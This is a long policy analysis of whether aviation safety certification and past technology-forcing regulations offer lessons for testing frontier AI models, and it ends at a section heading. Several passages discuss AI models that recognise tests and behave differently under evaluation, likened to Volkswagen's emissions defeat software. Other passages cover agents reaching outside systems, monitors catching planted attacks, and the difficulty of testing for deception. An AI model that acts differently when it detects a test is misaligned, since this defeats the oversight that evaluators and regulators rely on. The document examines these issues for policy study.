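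## Does aviation's practice carry over to AI evaluation tools?

Governments could copy two practices from aviation: demanding extensive proof before approval, and requiring imperfect safety equipment early and improving it in service. Frontier AI lacks most of the conditions that make extensive proof possible. The second practice carries over much better.

Dario Amodei wants governments to copy aviation's demand for proof by making testing compulsory and having the power to block or reverse a model's release. He limits the comparison with aircraft to AI's current stage, writing that the most powerful systems may soon be more like nuclear weapons material and would then need stricter rules. Singapore's minister for digital development, Josephine Teo, was less definite, writing in September 2026 that AI may eventually need a safety regime similar to civil aviation's, according to The Straits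 Times' *AI industry can learn from aviation and nuclear safety*. She thinks more research and testing are needed, but wants Singapore to start building safeguards now.

### Models change faster than approvals

The FAA (2026) approved the Boeing 737 MAX-7 in August after "almost a decade" of review, although the aircraft is a variant of one it had already certified. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and had released two successors by early December. Even a one-year review would end after most customers had moved to a newer model.

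Aviation regulators face a small version of this problem with machine learning. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed once in use, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing as it operates. A manufacturer may retrain a learned system on new flight data but must assure the safety of every new version, which limits how often it can update the system.

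Regulators also need to decide when old evidence still counts. Zietsman writes that under DO-330, aviation's standard for software tools used in certification, an earlier approval stands if nothing has changed. If only the tool's environment has changed, the applicant must show that the new one is equivalent. If the tool itself has changed, the applicant works out which evidence still holds and replaces the rest. Under a similar rule for AI, a company that gave its coding agent internet access would have to repeat the relevant tests, even if the model was the same.

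The short product lives of AI models are a reason for governments to act early, using checks that take days or weeks, and not to copy aviation's long approvals. If a government waits for researchers to fully validate a test on today's models, the test may no longer suit the models on sale by then.

### A product with no fixed purpose

A collision-avoidance system has one job, and engineers can list the conditions in which it must work. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) wants AI systems to be specified in the same way. In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) asks for evidence that a system works safely "within its declared operational domain" and suggests that authorities also ask applicants what the system should not be used for.

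Companies sell the same frontier model for writing code, answering medical questions and controlling other software. Nobody can list all the conditions it will be used in, so tests can cover only a small share of them. This is a good reason to wait before creating any official approval that declares a general-purpose model safe.

The difficulty of defining what to test is a much weaker reason to delay rules for a particular use of AI. A regulator could ask whether a coding agent stays inside a sealed network while it fixes bugs, a question testers can define. EASA also ties the amount of evidence to how much people rely on the system. A tool may need no formal approval if somebody independently checks everything it produces. By the same reasoning, a company that lets an agent change live software without review would need far more evidence than one whose engineers inspect every change.

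### Three billion hours without a failure

Aviation limits catastrophic failures to one per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that a system meets this limit would require three billion hours of operation without a failure. That would take about 342,000 years for one unit running continuously, or 34 years for 10,000 units.

In 1993, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli examined whether software engineers could find a faster way to measure reliability. Their paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a 10-hour mission. A tester would expect to wait 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, to see it fail once.

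One possible shortcut is to fix faults as they appear and extrapolate from the improvement. In one experiment, a program's failure rate per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. Butler and Finelli fitted a curve to those figures and found that the program would need 23 repairs to reach the required level. Finding the last of those faults would take about 340,000 years.

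Another is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the majority decide. If each version failed once in a million runs, and the failures were independent, two would fail together only about three times in a trillion. But programmers tend to make mistakes in the same difficult places. When Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Testers also can't easily rule out shared faults, because a fault that makes two versions fail together once in 10 million hours would probably not appear in a century of testing.

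Other specialists broadly agree. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood calls the levels of reliability that anyone can justify scientifically "relatively modest". In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) shows that engineers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case, but doubts that doing so is always practical.

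AI models have one advantage over aircraft: companies can copy them. A million copies could complete three billion hours of tests in about four months. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on the Zero Energy hacking test cost about $11 an hour, and at that price the tests would cost roughly $33 billion. Someone would also have to judge whether each result was acceptable.

Testing against less demanding limits is affordable. To show that a model fails less than once in 100,000 hours, a tester would need 300,000 hours without a failure, costing about $3.3 million. That failure rate could be good enough for many products. But if customers used the model for 100 million hours a year, it could still fail 1,000 times.

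### Design evidence that AI models lack

Butler and Finelli saw two options and liked neither. Regulators could accept a failure rate high enough to test, or stop trying to prove reliability by experiment. For its most critical software, aviation relies on evidence about the design, such as records tracing every requirement to code and a test. Engineers have to plan for this from the start. Johnson and Butler argue in *Design for Validation* that mathematical proof is practical only if designers built the system to allow it, and that accurate reliability calculations are practical only if few parts interact and engineers can model the failures simply.

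The developers of a neural network choose the data and the training method, but the network's behaviour comes from numerical weights set during training. The FAA acknowledges that this leaves the links between requirements and design "broken", because nobody can match a particular weight to a particular requirement. The FAA's *Technical Discipline* page, a separate account of its research, concludes that assuring such systems "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance".

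Very small networks are an exception. ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones, can use networks of about 300 neurons to reproduce a table of correct manoeuvres. Researchers have proved mathematically that such networks meet exact safety requirements. But Levy and Perl report that the method becomes impractical beyond a few thousand neurons. Frontier models are vastly larger than that. The method also requires full access to the network. Even for ACAS Xu, the proof holds only if its assumptions are true, including that the sensors are perfect.

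Governments should therefore wait before treating a pass as proof that a model almost never fails catastrophically. Researchers would first need much better ways to find out what a large model has learned and how it will use that knowledge, because more hours of the same tests would not provide that proof. This is no reason to delay tests for common failures, which need far fewer runs.

### What aviation regulators will not yet approve

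The FAA's 2024 roadmap acknowledges that the industry lacks a method for assuring the safety of AI. It calls existing software guidance "not adequate" for learned systems. The agency is working with companies on individual projects and wants them to gain experience with small drones, experimental aircraft and functions whose failure would have only minor effects. It regards AI that keeps learning in operation as a research topic, and such AI may need new rules such as repeated certification.

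EASA sorts AI by how much it does without people. At level 0, software gathers and analyses information with no link to decisions. At level 1 it assists people, at level 2 it works with them and can act under their oversight, and at level 3 it operates with little or no human involvement. EASA's March 2024 guidance covers levels 1 and 2. In November 2025 the agency formally proposed general specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. Unmanned Airspace reports that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would build them into the rules for particular areas of aviation.

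In June 2026, EASA (2026) released draft guidance that covers level 3 and reinforcement learning, which companies use to train frontier models, but the agency calls the draft exploratory. EASA still listed large language models among the emerging technologies to be discussed at a September event. In its roadmap, EASA expects fully autonomous airliners around 2050, while the FAA gives no date, as Weitering noted in *FAA Issues First Artificial Intelligence Roadmap* (2024).

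Neither agency is simply waiting. EASA encourages "controlled experimentation with AI in lower-risk areas" (Bailey, 2025, *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*). It may first approve a system that warns of a runway overrun, then one that detects other aircraft (Dubois, *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*). Machine learning has also helped engineers design the successor to TCAS II, the collision-avoidance system that airliners carry.

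The FAA is also funding research into harder cases. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) studies a hypothetical system that uses cameras to steer a landing aircraft to the centre of the runway. Paul and colleagues assume that a failure could be catastrophic, and they build a safety argument on three claims: the system's purpose is right, the system fulfils it, and anything else the system does is harmless. The last claim would be especially hard to support for a general-purpose model. They call their results promising but say more work is needed, and their report is not FAA policy. Another study, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), concludes that assurance and certification methods still need significant advances.

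Aviation regulators, whom AI companies are asked to imitate, would not yet approve a frontier model for a critical job in an aircraft. They allow machine learning where a failure would do little harm, and use the experience to decide what to allow next. A government could regulate AI agents the same way, for instance by letting them draft changes to a power grid's software long before letting them install any.

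### Two attempts to adapt aviation's methods

Levy and Perl want to give AI regulators something like aviation's numerical limits. A regulator would set the highest acceptable failure rate and the range of inputs for which it must hold. A statistical tool called RoMA would then check the model. RoMA makes small random changes to an input and records the model's confidence in the wrong answer it scores highest. It fits a bell curve to those confidence scores and uses the curve to estimate how often the model would choose a wrong answer.

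The plan forces officials to state publicly how much risk they accept, which AI laws rarely do, and keeps that political decision separate from the test. But at aviation's level of safety, the test would need an impractical number of samples. Levy and Perl's example is a car's automatic braking camera, with a limit of one failure in a billion. They mention that Hoeffding's inequality can be used to calculate how many samples the tester needs, but don't give the number. For 99% confidence it is ln(100) ÷ (2 × (10⁻⁹)²), or about 2.3 billion billion samples. At a million samples a second, the test would take about 73,000 years.

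RoMA is also too coarse for such a limit. When its estimate for a language model was compared with exact counts, the error was 0.17 percentage points, which is small enough for many purposes but 1.7 million times the limit in the braking example. The method does not cover deliberate attacks or inputs outside the agreed range. Its formal guarantee also fails when the scores don't follow a bell curve, which often happens when a language model's inputs contain typing errors. Levy and Perl present their example as a proof of concept and have not yet certified a real system. Their method could help a regulator check a narrow product against a modest limit, but it can't show that a product meets aviation's strictest one.

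Zietsman accepts that aviation's rules for tracing requirements don't work for AI models, and instead applies them to the written instructions that govern a model. A company can check whether the instructions for a coding agent define success, set limits, explain how someone will verify the work and specify when the instructions expire. Zietsman scored 34 instruction files on seven qualities; 32 scored below half marks, and none specified when it would expire.

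That last result is useful because a missing expiry date is easy to check and fix. The overall scores are less informative because Zietsman designed the scoring system and admits that using it to find a gap does not validate it. The paper also does not show that agents with better instructions cause fewer accidents, and Zietsman accepts that a complete document cannot make a model obey it. A law could already reasonably require companies to state the limits and expiry conditions of a test or safety plan, but a well-written plan should not count as evidence that the model is safe.

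### Short records and disputed dangers

Aviation regulators could derive their one-in-a-billion limit because they had decades of accident figures. A frontier model has no service record when it is released, and customers may replace it before anyone has studied how it behaved. But AI systems can build up a service record quickly. Anthropic's 2026 search for models that had reached outside systems covered about 481 million transcripts, far more than any team could produce by testing a model by hand.

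Those transcripts become a service record only if companies keep them, look for failures and count those failures in similar ways. Short records are therefore a reason for governments to require monitoring and reporting early, though they are too short to justify precise failure limits yet.

Alan Tan, who teaches aviation law at the National University of Singapore, told The Straits Times that nobody disputes the need for rigorous aircraft safety, but that there is little agreement on how much priority AI safety should get. The leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business have called for slower development. President Trump rejected those calls, fearing that China could overtake the United States, and China warned against "fearmongering". Tan thinks the two countries have to lead on safeguards, and that a United Nations agency for AI could follow.

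Without some agreement, nobody can rank AI failures by how much harm they do, the way aviation regulators rank aircraft failures. Officials would have to decide case by case which risks are unacceptable, and companies could fairly suspect political motives. Amodei wants the law to limit the blocking power to four named risks and to protect against political favouritism.

The dispute is not a reason to wait or to act early, because more time might either bring agreement or harden the two sides. Aircraft first crossed borders without a global regime, under national laws and agreements between countries. The 1944 Chicago Convention later led to the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations body for aviation. Governments can start with AI dangers that few people dispute, such as a model breaking into someone else's computers.

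### A system that can recognise a test

A wing bends the same way whether or not it is being tested, so engineers can use a ground test to predict how it will bend in flight. A frontier model, however, may behave differently when it detects signs of a test. Butler and Finelli's calculation assumes that software has the same chance of failing on every input, and they note that measuring reliability becomes even harder if that chance varies. If a model fails less often in tests than in use, evaluators could still overestimate its reliability after three billion hours of testing without a failure.

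Aviation has no ready solution to the problem that an AI model may behave differently in tests than in real use. This problem is the strongest reason to wait before making release depend on tests for deception. It matters less when a test finds a dangerous skill. It is also a reason to start monitoring real use early, since testers will need to compare a model's behaviour in both settings to measure the difference.

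### What carries over

Hassan Shahidi, who heads the non-profit Flight Safety Foundation, told The Straits Times that aviation learned through accidents and urged the AI industry not to "wait for a catastrophe to build the safety architecture". He recommends rigorous testing before companies deploy high-risk systems, which runs into all the difficulties with proof. His other recommendation, to adopt aviation's culture of learning, is much easier to follow. Under ICAO's rules, investigators try to establish what happened and prevent a repeat, without assigning blame or liability. Shahidi considers this culture particularly relevant to AI.

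No-blame investigation could make engineers at AI companies more willing to describe what went wrong, if a law kept what they tell investigators out of lawsuits. The protection should not cover hiding an incident, or a company could delay its report without penalty. In American aviation, the NTSB investigates accidents and the FAA enforces the rules. A similar division would let AI investigators promise confidentiality without weakening enforcement.

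Investigators also need records, such as the edit history that revealed what OpenAI's agents had written on a German wiki. Requiring companies to record what their AI agents do would serve the same purpose as requiring flight recorders, and as with early flight recorders, the records would be useful even if they missed a lot. Companies would have to protect customers' private data, which makes this requirement more delicate than storing an aircraft's altitude and speed. Dave and colleagues argue that compulsory disclosure, independent audits and incident reports keep aviation information reliable where private incentives would not.

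Regulators can also copy aviation's practice of matching the required evidence to the possible harm, and its rule that the applicant must show that old evidence still applies. They can't yet copy the one-in-a-billion limit or the type certificate, because no AI company can produce the evidence these require.

The history of aviation warning devices is a less reliable guide, because those devices backed up trained pilots in certified aircraft. An AI monitor may be the main protection on a system that has passed no comparable approval and runs unsupervised, so there may be nothing else to catch what it misses. A law that requires such monitors should also require companies to keep their other precautions, such as limits on what an agent can access, until someone has measured how much the monitors miss.

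## Did early requirements in other industries make unproven equipment better?

A common argument for requiring AI tests now is that the requirement will improve the tests. Economists call a rule technology-forcing if it sets a requirement that existing technology cannot yet meet, in order to bring about technology that can. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth (2016) calls the US Clean Air Act of 1970 probably the most famous American example. That law mostly worked, but rules on airbags, automatic train braking and the scanning of private messages had much more trouble.

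### Car emissions

Under a 1960 law, California would require pollution controls on new cars only after at least two developers had shown that their devices worked at a reasonable cost. This gave carmakers a reason not to develop such devices. In early 1964, they said they could not install controls before the 1967 models. That June, the state approved four devices, all from independent suppliers, and within months the carmakers announced that they could fit their own controls to 1966 models.

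Congress took the opposite approach in December 1970, when it required new cars to emit 90% less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons (mostly unburnt fuel) by the 1975 model year than the limits for 1970 models allowed. It also required a similar cut in nitrogen oxides by the following model year. No production car could meet these limits at the time. Lee Iacocca, then a Ford executive, warned that the bill could stop car production after 1 January 1975.

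The most promising device was the catalytic converter, a canister in the exhaust where metals such as platinum turn carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons into carbon dioxide and water. Engineers already understood how it worked, but leaded petrol ruined the metals.

The law let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) suspend the limits for a year if carmakers couldn't meet them, so the agency had to find out what was possible. Vinsel's *Establishing the State of the Art* describes an "information vacuum" created by a 1969 legal settlement that forbade the carmakers to share research on emission controls. The EPA held hearings and assessed the technology itself between 1972 and 1975. It refused a suspension in 1972, lost in court, and granted one in 1973.

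The EPA replaced the suspended limits with weaker ones that were still strict enough that carmakers put converters on most 1975 models. *Policy Evolution Under the Clean Air Act* notes that the agency also introduced rules in 1974 requiring unleaded petrol in cars with converters. After more delays, the full limits took effect in 1980 for hydrocarbons and 1981 for carbon monoxide, and Congress loosened the target for nitrogen oxides. The carmakers were partly right about the date, but wrong that the law might stop production.

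New cars are now 99% cleaner than in 1970, according to Resilience's *How California's war on smog and its ambitious car pollution rules* (2026), though much of the improvement came from later rules. In 1997 the EPA estimated that the Clean Air Act had cost $523 billion by 1990 and brought benefits worth about $22 trillion. Those figures include factories and power stations, so they don't show whether the 1975 car limits were worth their cost.

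### Airbags

In July 1969, when few Americans wore seat belts, the US Department of Transportation proposed requiring cars to protect people who took no action. Carmakers could do this with an airbag or a belt that fastened automatically. Airbags existed, but hardly anyone had used one on the road.

A 1970 U.S. rule required passive restraints, such as airbags, for the front seats of cars by July 1973. By 1972 the deadline had moved to August 1975, and in 1977 the Department of Transportation changed it to a gradual introduction from the 1982 model year, according to the U.S. Department of Justice.

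A weak measuring tool caused part of the delay. Chrysler and other carmakers sued, and in December 1972 a federal appeals court ruled that the government could require technology the industry still had to develop. But the court delayed the rule because the specification for the crash-test dummy was too loose to guarantee repeatable results.

Public anger caused more delay. As a temporary alternative, carmakers could fit a device that stopped a car from starting until people in the front seats had buckled up. Drivers hated it, and in 1974 Congress banned the department from requiring it. In 1976 the transportation secretary judged automatic restraints feasible but feared another backlash, so he suspended the requirement and proposed a trial of up to 500,000 cars. His successor dropped the trial and issued the 1977 rule.

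The Reagan administration repealed that rule in 1981. The department had expected airbags in about 60% of new cars, but carmakers planned to use automatic belts in about 99%, and owners could detach most of these. Officials no longer expected the benefits to justify the cost of about $1 billion. The U.S. Supreme Court overturned the repeal in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Co.* (1983). It described the industry's long resistance to airbags as "the regulatory equivalent of war" and reasoned that if the belts were too easy to detach, the department should at least have considered requiring airbags.

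A new rule brought automatic restraints into all new cars by September 1989. In 1991 Congress required airbags in all new cars by September 1997, 28 years after the first proposal.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) estimates that frontal airbags saved about 50,000 lives between 1987 and 2017. Early airbags also killed about 290 people, many of them children, in low-speed crashes. This was partly because the official test used an unbelted dummy the size of an average man in a crash at 30 miles an hour, so carmakers built airbags forceful enough to stop an unbelted man. Regulators later added dummies that represented small women and children.

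The long delay almost certainly led to many deaths, but nobody can say how many. In 1977 the government expected automatic restraints to save about 12,000 lives a year. NHTSA estimated that airbags saved 2,790 lives in 2017, though by then most people wore seat belts.

### Positive train control

Positive train control (PTC) stops a train automatically if the driver is about to pass a red signal or take a curve too fast. In September 2008 a commuter train in Los Angeles passed a red signal and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. Within five weeks a new law required railways to install PTC on their main passenger lines, and on many freight lines, by the end of 2015.

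A few such systems already existed, including one on part of Amtrak's line between Washington and Boston. But trains often run on another company's track, so the law required the different systems to work together, which nobody had achieved on a national scale.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that most railways expected to miss the deadline. GAO's *Positive Train Control* (2013) also warned of financial and operational risks from installing PTC while suppliers were still developing key parts. GAO recommended a later deadline and provisional certification, according to SMART Union's *GAO issues PTC report, urges flexibility*. In 2015 GAO reported that 20 of the 29 railways it reviewed expected to finish one to five years late.

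Congress could not enforce the original deadline without stopping trains, so in October 2015 it moved the deadline to the end of 2018 and allowed extensions of up to two years. Senator John Thune told a 2018 Senate hearing that, according to reports at the time, no railway could have met the original date.

Insurance Journal (2018) reported that by early 2018 positive train control (PTC) was operating on 45% of track owned by freight railways and 24% of that owned by passenger railways. That winter, crashes in Washington State and South Carolina killed five people, and investigators said PTC could have prevented both. Almost all of the 42 railways still covered by the rule received two-year extensions, according to Progressive Railroading's *Railroads report PTC progress, but some face 'compressed' schedules to meet deadline* (2020). The railways finished in December 2020, five years after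 the original deadline.

The law turned a few separate systems into a national one, but at a cost far above the expected safety benefits. In 2010 the Federal Railroad Administration estimated that positive train control (PTC) would cost $9.5 billion to $13.2 billion over 20 years and bring safety benefits worth $440 million to $674 million. A rule can therefore force a technology into use and still be a poor way to spend money on safety.

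### Scanning private messages

The UK's attempt has produced the least so far. Apps such as WhatsApp and Signal use end-to-end encryption, so only the sender and recipient can read a message. To find images of child sexual abuse in these apps, software would probably have to check each image on the user's phone before the app encrypted it.

The *Online Safety Act 2023* lets the communications regulator, Ofcom, require such checks in two ways. Ofcom can order a service to use an accredited tool, which is one that meets minimum accuracy standards approved by the government. It can also order the service to use its "best endeavours" to develop or find a tool that meets those standards. This second power is technology-forcing. The Act sets no deadline, so Ofcom would have to choose one for each order.

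The technology was at an early stage. Before the Act, the government offered five organisations up to £85,000 each to build prototypes, according to Safety Tech Network's *Safety Tech Challenge Fund*. *Towards a Framework for Evaluating CSAM Prevention and Detection Tools* (Peersman, Llanos and colleagues, 2023) evaluated the results and concluded that a service could not guarantee confidentiality if software checked every message before encryption. Bentham's Gaze's *A well-executed exercise in snake oil evaluation* (2023) called the challenge "intellectually dishonest", because encryption is meant to stop outsiders learning anything about a message. Signal, WhatsApp and Apple opposed the power, and some companies said they would rather leave the UK than comply, according to IET's *Lords amend Ofcom's powers to scan encrypted messages*.

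In September 2023 a minister, Lord Parkinson, assured the House of Lords that Ofcom could not require a technology that did not exist. Lord Moylan replied that the Bill didn't say so, as the transcript in Parallel Parliament's *Online Safety Bill* (2023) shows. Moylan had a point, because the Act requires an accredited tool to be accurate but not to work without weakening encryption. In May 2026 Ofcom said it would assess technical feasibility in every case, according to A&O Shearman's *Ofcom publishes article detailing its 2026 priorities for online safety*.

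The power came into force in January 2024, but Ofcom couldn't use it without accuracy standards. In February, Ofcom (2026) told Parliament that this part of the law was still inactive and that Ofcom could not yet assess any technology. The UK government published the standards on 4 September in *Minimum standards of accuracy in the detection of terrorism and CSEA content* (2026). Ofcom still had to set up an accreditation scheme after that. Because no tool is in compulsory use, nobody can measure what the power costs or how many children it protects.

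The draft standards in Ofcom's *Accreditation for terrorism/CSEA content detection technology* (2026) set no maximum error rate. Developers answer questions about their tool, and an assessor gives each answer five points for robust evidence, one for evidence with notable limitations, or none. To be accredited, a tool needs 60% of the available points overall, 80% for how well its developer has measured its performance, and 40% on each other objective. Ofcom rejected compulsory independent testing, according to MLex's *UK regulator sets out standards for online child abuse, terrorism detection tools* (2026). Accreditation doesn't assess how a tool performs in an encrypted app, which Ofcom expects to consider when it decides whether to issue an order.

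Ofcom has made more progress with hash matching, which major platforms already use to compare uploaded files with digital fingerprints of known illegal images. In November 2026 Ofcom announced wider duties to use hash matching and a requirement for certain services to look for previously unknown images with automated tools. The duties are expected to take effect from early 2027 if Parliament approves, according to the Society for Computers and Law's *Ofcom raises the bar on tackling child sexual abuse material*.

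### What separated success from failure

| Case | Measurable target | Deadline | Freedom to choose the method | Check on cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car emissions | Grams of pollutant per mile | Five to six years late, with interim limits | Yes | Laboratory tests, later road tests |
| Automatic restraints | Forces on a crash-test dummy | 16 years late | Yes, including detachable belts | Crash tests |
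| Positive train control | Types of accident the system must prevent | Five years late | Some, but systems had to work together | Federal certification |
| Message scanning | No fixed error rate | None in the Act | Depends on the order | Review of developers' evidence |

The car emissions law had a clear target, and officials could already measure exhaust gases when Congress set it. Tests of AI hacking ability come closest to this because they can be graded objectively. Monitors could also have a target, such as the share of planted attacks they catch. Nobody knows how to write a comparable target for a test of deception.

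None of the three American deadlines held. The emissions deadline still achieved much of its purpose because the EPA's interim limits kept pressure on carmakers during the delay. The railways had no comparable interim target in 2015, so Congress had to choose between stopping trains and changing the date. An AI law that barred all untested models from release starting on a single date could also be postponed, and the European Union has already postponed some duties in its AI Act. A duty to run tests and publish the results is easier to enforce on time because a government can fine a late company without withdrawing its product.

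Being able to choose their own method helped carmakers meet the emissions limits, but it also let them plan to meet the restraint rule with belts that owners could detach. AI developers can test a model in many ways, and a company free to choose would be tempted to pick the easiest. Legislators can leave the method open only if meeting the target would achieve the result they want.

AI evaluation is weakest against cheating. From the 2009 model year, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that recognised the official emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on only during it. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. University researchers found the excess by driving the cars with portable measuring equipment, and the EPA announced the violation in September 2015. An AI model can also recognise a test, even if nobody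 has programmed it to cheat. Anyone could rent a Volkswagen and measure its exhaust, but the records of how a model behaves in real use belong to the company and its customers, so a law would need to give independent testers access to some of them.

### The trouble with famous cases

Four cases cannot show how often technology-forcing rules work. Scholars and journalists write much more about dramatic successes and long legal fights than about rules that officials quietly withdrew, such as the first American requirements for flight recorders. A list of famous examples probably makes these rules look more effective than they are. It may also leave out successes where companies complied and nobody sued.

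Even a clear success, such as the catalytic converter, might have come without the law. European emission limits did not effectively require converters on all new petrol cars until 1993. Before then, European carmakers fitted converters to cars they exported to the United States while selling many similar models at home without them. This is strong evidence that the American law put converters into cars sooner, but weaker evidence that it caused their invention, because engineers were working on them before 1970.

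The history of airbags supports the same conclusion. General Motors sold about 10,000 cars with airbags in the mid-1970s and then stopped offering them, so a company that can build a safety device won't necessarily keep selling it.

### Forcing a better test is harder than forcing a better product

In the three American cases, the law required a product to improve, and officials checked it with separate tests. With AI evaluation, the test itself has to improve, which changes the incentives. A carmaker that built a cleaner engine could sell more cars, but an AI company that builds a tougher test will find more faults in its own models and may have to delay their release. A duty to improve the tests is therefore more likely to work if independent evaluators do much of the development, as independent suppliers did in California in 1964.

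Cars improved a great deal under testing requirements, but the tests lagged behind, often until somebody discovered a serious failure. The EPA introduced its basic driving test in the 1970s but did not add tests for aggressive driving and air conditioning use until 1996. Crash tests did not properly represent children until airbags had killed some of them.

Testing a measuring tool also requires cases where the right answer is known. For Ofcom, people can label images as illegal or harmless and check whether the software agrees. Ofcom still chose to grade developers' evidence instead of setting an error rate. AI researchers have no large collection of models they know are deceptive, so they can't easily count how many a test misses.

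Planted faults would give AI tests a measurable target. A government could hide security holes in test networks, or harmful actions in an agent's records, and require evaluators and monitors to find a rising share of them by set dates. This could work soon for hacking tests and monitors. For deception tests, a deadline could produce tests that are good only at catching planted habits, which may be easier to find than natural ones. Paying for research and requiring companies to publish their results would probably improve deception tests more than a deadline would.

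## What have governments required of AI companies so far?

Neither the European Union nor the United States legally requires a frontier model to pass a safety test before release, though both impose lighter duties. European legislators did set requirements that AI for sensitive uses such as hiring must meet before release, but in July 2026 they postponed them because the technical standards were late.

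The table compares the main rules and proposals by the four duties a law can impose.

| Rule | Status, early December 2026 | Disclose | Test and report | Act on results | Pass before release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | In force | Mostly to regulators | Yes | Yes | No |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, often by self-assessment |
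| US executive order of June 2026 | In force | No | Voluntary | No | No |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill in Congress | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| California's SB 53 | In force | Yes | As the company's own safety plan provides | As the company's own safety plan provides | No |
| California's November recommendations | Proposal | Yes | Yes | Yes | State could order a shutdown |

### Europe's duty to test frontier models

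The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, came into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. Its strictest rules for model developers cover general-purpose models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk. By default, that means any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations.

Developers of these models must evaluate them with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, and attack them to find weaknesses. They must also reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft, but they don't need approval before releasing a model.

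The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can examine a model directly, restrict its sale in Europe, and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Amendments that summer changed much of the Act but left the duties on general-purpose models unchanged (Steptoe, *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, 2026).

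European legislators required state-of-the-art evaluation of frontier models before anyone had settled what it consists of, as El Filali and Bedar complained. Developers can follow a code of practice in the meantime, but doing so creates no legal presumption that they have complied, according to the preamble to the European Parliament and Council's amending *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

The vague wording is useful because the duty becomes more demanding as tests improve. But a developer can't know in advance whether its tests are good enough, and the Commission will find it hard to punish a company for choosing a weak test while experts disagree about what makes a test strong.

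### Why Europe postponed its high-risk rules

The Act has separate rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or AI safety components in medical devices. Before selling one, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the Act's requirements. Providers assess most stand-alone systems themselves, and only biometric systems in this group may need an outside assessor.

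The rules for stand-alone systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but Pala (2026) reports that EU governments approved a postponement on 29 June. Those rules will now apply from 2 December 2027, a delay of 16 months. The rules for AI built into other products will apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

Legislators gave their reasons in the preamble. The standards bodies had not finished the official European standards that companies normally follow to show they comply, and national governments were late in setting up the authorities that would enforce the rules. Without a standard, every maker of hiring software would have had to decide for itself what counted as accurate enough, perhaps with no regulator to ask. The legislators concluded that keeping the date risked a significant, unjustified rise in costs.

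They also tried to ease the shortage of outside assessors. Organisations that already assess products under older EU laws may, under certain conditions, assess high-risk AI for 18 months from 27 July 2026 while they seek full approval. But that period ends in January 2028, about six months before the rules for products apply. Organisations still waiting for approval then will have to stop assessing high-risk AI shortly before companies most need assessments.

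*A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the delay only bought Brussels more time. Campaigners blame industry pressure for the delay. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl found that 69% of Commission meetings in 2025 were with business groups and 16% with non-governmental organisations (reported in *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, Soares, 2026). Lobbying may explain why politicians were willing to delay, but it doesn't show that the standards were ready.

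In the same amendments, legislators imposed one new duty without waiting for a standard. From December 2026, the amendments ban AI systems that make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or any sexual images of children. A general image generator breaks the ban if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and its provider lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. The safeguards must match the state of the art and demonstrably reduce the problem, but the law sets no acceptable failure rate. Marie Seck and Magdalena Maier of CDT Europe had complained that earlier drafts did little to explain what counted as effective.

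Legislators therefore accepted much of the uncertainty for image generators that they had found unacceptable for hiring software. The difference is defensible because few people dispute the harm, and providers can test their safeguards by trying to get round them. Testing whether hiring software treats people fairly is much harder.

### Systems that may never have to comply

The postponement could also exempt more systems, because the high-risk rules are not retroactive. A system already on the market when the rules begin is exempt unless its provider significantly changes the design. Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the Act, told Soares that hiring software launched before December 2027 could stay outside the Act indefinitely.

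Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of the European Parliament, called this a loophole. He warned that it encourages companies to launch their riskiest systems early, since those would face the most obligations. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory also fears that companies will race to market before the deadline.

These objections date from April, before the amendments passed, but the final text does not remove the problem. The exemption covers a type and model of system, so a provider that lawfully sells one copy before the deadline can keep selling new copies of the same design afterwards. A company that sells its hiring software to one employer in November 2027 could sell it to thousands more in 2030 without new certification.

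Supporters of the postponement reply that companies and regulators could not have met the original date. This is persuasive because, without standards and in some places without an enforcer, the rules would probably have led to improvised paperwork or widespread non-compliance. But the argument only justifies a later date. Legislators could have postponed the rules and also set a final date for older systems to comply, as they did for systems intended for public authorities, which must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same.

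The exemption was part of the Act from the start, so the postponement made an existing gap larger. The exemption's effect will depend on how often providers change their systems. Software built on a frontier model changes often, and replacing the model would probably count as a significant change. A simpler program that scores job applications could run unchanged for a decade. Its provider would also have a reason to avoid major safety improvements, since they could end the exemption.

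### Washington's voluntary review

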